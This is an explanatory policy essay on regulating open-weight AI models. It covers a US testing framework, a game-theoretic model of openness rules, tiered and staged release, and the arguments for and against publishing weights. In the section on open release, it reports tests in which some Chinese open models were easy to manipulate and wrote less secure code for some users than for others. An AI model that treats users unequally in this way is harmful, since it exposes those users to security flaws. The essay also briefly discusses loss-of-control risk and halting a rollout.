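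The United States initially left open models out of its voluntary testing framework. The version that officials showed companies on 4 August 2026 covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That version also stated that it did not restrict open models after release. The White House also told American companies that it would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

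One practical argument for the exclusion was that a voluntary framework depends on cooperation, which the government could hardly expect from Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, made this point in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models. Testing only American models might have slowed them while their Chinese competitors carried on as before. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

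However, the government has more to gain from testing an open model before release than from testing a closed one. If officials later find a problem in a hosted model, they can ask the company to add a filter, as they did with Fable. They can't do this once people have downloaded the weights. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the exclusion covered the models that worried Washington most, and that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

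Officials seem to have had doubts from the start, since they told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering adding open models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) summarises a WIRED report of 12 August that the White House planned to include open models once they matched the most advanced closed ones. The administration does not appear to have announced the change since, but it could have made it without telling the public. The framework is secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to say which models have been reviewed.

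### Whether rules can make developers open their models

Rewards for openness may not persuade the companies whose models matter most. Qiu and colleagues examined this with a mathematical model of two companies. The first makes a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The second may fine-tune that model for a particular field. A regulator sets an openness threshold and a penalty for falling short of it. The penalty could be a fine or the cost of paperwork that open developers can skip.

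The companies first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, and the second company decides how much to improve it. Openness makes the model cheaper to improve. It also improves the developer's reputation and shifts the cost of running the model to its users, but the developer can charge less for it. The developer keeps the model closed and accepts the penalty if

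F < t · [q₀ + (δ − g − h) · q₁]

where q₀ is the model's original performance and q₁ its performance after fine-tuning. The developer's share of the revenue is δ, its gain in reputation is g, and the cost of hosting is h, all per unit of performance. The first q₀ is there because the paper assumes that a better model costs more to document and release safely.

Suppose q₀ is fixed at 1, q₁ at 1.1, δ at 0.5, g at 0.15 and h at 0.05. With a threshold of 0.25, the right-hand side is about 0.33. A penalty of 0.2 would cost the developer money without leading it to open the model, while a penalty of 0.4 would persuade it to meet the threshold. If the regulator raised the threshold to 0.5, the developer would lose money by complying. A penalty of 0.6 would then make it abandon the model, because staying closed would lose money too.

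Qiu and colleagues find that when the original model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both its developer and a second company that builds on it, because the second company has more reason to improve the model. When the model is already strong, a rule can at most shift money from the developer to the second company. If this is right, the EU's exemption gives leading developers little incentive to release their models openly, because they would have to give up a lot of revenue to avoid preparing some documents.

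The results depend on specific assumptions about costs and revenue, and the model includes no competing developer. The paper represents openness as a single number, so it cannot separate the effects of publishing weights from those of publishing data. It generally treats more openness and better performance as good, although Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. Their model can help predict whether a rule will make a developer open its AI model, but not whether that AI model will then give safe doses or refuse to help an attacker.

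### Releasing in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable for science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to health data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

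Vetted downloads carry a risk that sandboxes avoid, because a single leak can make the weights public for good. If each of n recipients independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

which is about 22% for 50 recipients and 63% for 200. A developer would therefore have to keep the group small or put most researchers in the sandbox.

Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models, so critics cannot easily accuse it of opposing open release. The framework adapts an earlier one based on the assumption that a developer could check users' identities, filter requests and withdraw a model. A developer loses these controls when it releases a model's weights, so Tse and colleagues recommend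 treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it scores above 70 on a test of hacking ability. One of its models scores 55 with safeguards on, but 75 after testers fine-tune it. The developer could still offer the model as a hosted service if the safeguards are reliable, but should not publish the weights.

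Tse and colleagues set the threshold by jointly judging what the model can do, who could misuse it, where people would use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. For example, if companies that make DNA to order screened every request, society could tolerate somewhat more capable models. The framework then sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should not release a red one.

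Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through an API, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer can therefore commit to open release and still stop at any point before publishing the weights.

The framework is voluntary and gives no formula for combining the four factors, so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same model. It also does not analyse loss of control over AI, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. That judgement seems hasty. When OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, the company could halt the rollout, which would have achieved much less if the weights had already been public.

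### The case for open release

Independent researchers can do much more with a model's weights than with a chatbot account. Nief and colleagues, for example, could trace a Qwen model's preference for cats and eagles to one word in its system prompt because the model's weights are public. Researchers can also repeat one another's work on exactly the same model, and security testers can use the same tools as an attacker. Once the weights are public, the company cannot choose who examines the model.

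Open models also create competition. Uren describes a congressional report from November 2026 that found American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, measured in tokens. This figure is a poor guide to the whole market because it omits both companies that run open models themselves and customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

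People can also adapt an open model to needs that a large company would ignore, such as supporting a language with few speakers or running in a clinic without reliable internet. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" compared with open ones. A government that wants to know what went into its model can start from Apertus 1.5 and examine the training data.

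Perhaps the best argument for openness is that no single company or government should decide how everyone's AI behaves. When someone at xAI edited Grok's prompt, the change affected all of Grok's users on X, whether they wanted it or not. Chinese developers built political restrictions into DeepSeek-R1, but outsiders could train many of them away because the weights were public. Dissidents and journalists have good reason to value the ability to remove such restrictions.

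Open release lets others change a model's behaviour, but it does not guarantee that they will do so well. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to manipulate than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A company that adopts such a model without testing it will pass these faults on to its customers. Most people also use whatever version an operator offers, so the choice of behaviour often passes from the developer to another company rather than to the user.

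### The case for limits

Advocates of limits stress that open release is irreversible. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. Waiting unnecessarily deprives the public of some months of use, while publishing a model that turns out to be dangerous creates a risk that lasts as long as the model is useful to attackers. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before an open release than before a hosted one, even if both models are probably safe.

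They also point out that some people will deliberately misuse a capable model, and that the developer of an open model may never learn of it. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models has not yet happened, but warn against treating that as proof of safety while the models keep improving.

A cautious developer can also do little alone to keep dangerous models from being released. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged as potentially useful for weapons of mass destruction, with an updated DeepSeek-R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks and was free to download. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4. But with no common standard, one company could publish a model that another would have withheld. Amodei has called for mandatory government reviews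 of both open and closed models. Five Democratic senators asked President Trump in August to work with Congress on permanent testing of the most advanced American models, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours competition, proposes a compromise between these positions. Leading American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, provided each model first passed an independent risk evaluation. Unlike the EU's exemption, the proposal would reward openness while still requiring tests of behaviour. The evaluations would have to be strict for this to work, because a developer could otherwise publish an unsafe model to keep its legal protection.

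### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the danger a new open model adds to what people can already do. If an equally capable model is already free to download, publishing another adds little. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier. They also complain that most evaluations still do not systematically compare new models with existing tools, so both sides often lack the evidence they need.

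Marginal risk can mislead when regulators judge each release separately. If every new open model makes attackers 10% more effective than the last, each step looks small, but after ten releases they are

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as effective. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the best open model of two years earlier.

Better measurements would not settle who should decide how a model behaves. Almost everyone agrees that a hospital's chatbot should not recommend unsafe doses, so it would be strange to let each hospital set its own standard. People disagree more about political and moral questions, where a range of models may be better than one set of answers chosen by a company or ministry. Someone could therefore support strict tests of medical accuracy and still want open models that a government cannot easily censor.

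The two sides also disagree about whether rules on deployers can replace rules on developers. Rules on deployers are often enough for ordinary errors. A hospital knows which questions its chatbot receives, can test it on them, and is easy for a regulator to find. Suppose 95% of dosing questions go through hospitals and similar organisations, and the rules prevent 80% of the errors in those answers. If the error rate is the same everywhere, the rules prevent 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of all dosing errors without restricting the developer.

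The same calculation fails for deliberate misuse, because attackers will choose private copies that the rules do not reach. The rules will prevent almost no attacks if they cover 95% of users but the other 5% includes nearly everyone planning one. The developer is the last party that can reliably reduce the risk from those copies, by filtering the training data, testing what others could turn the model into, or not publishing the weights.
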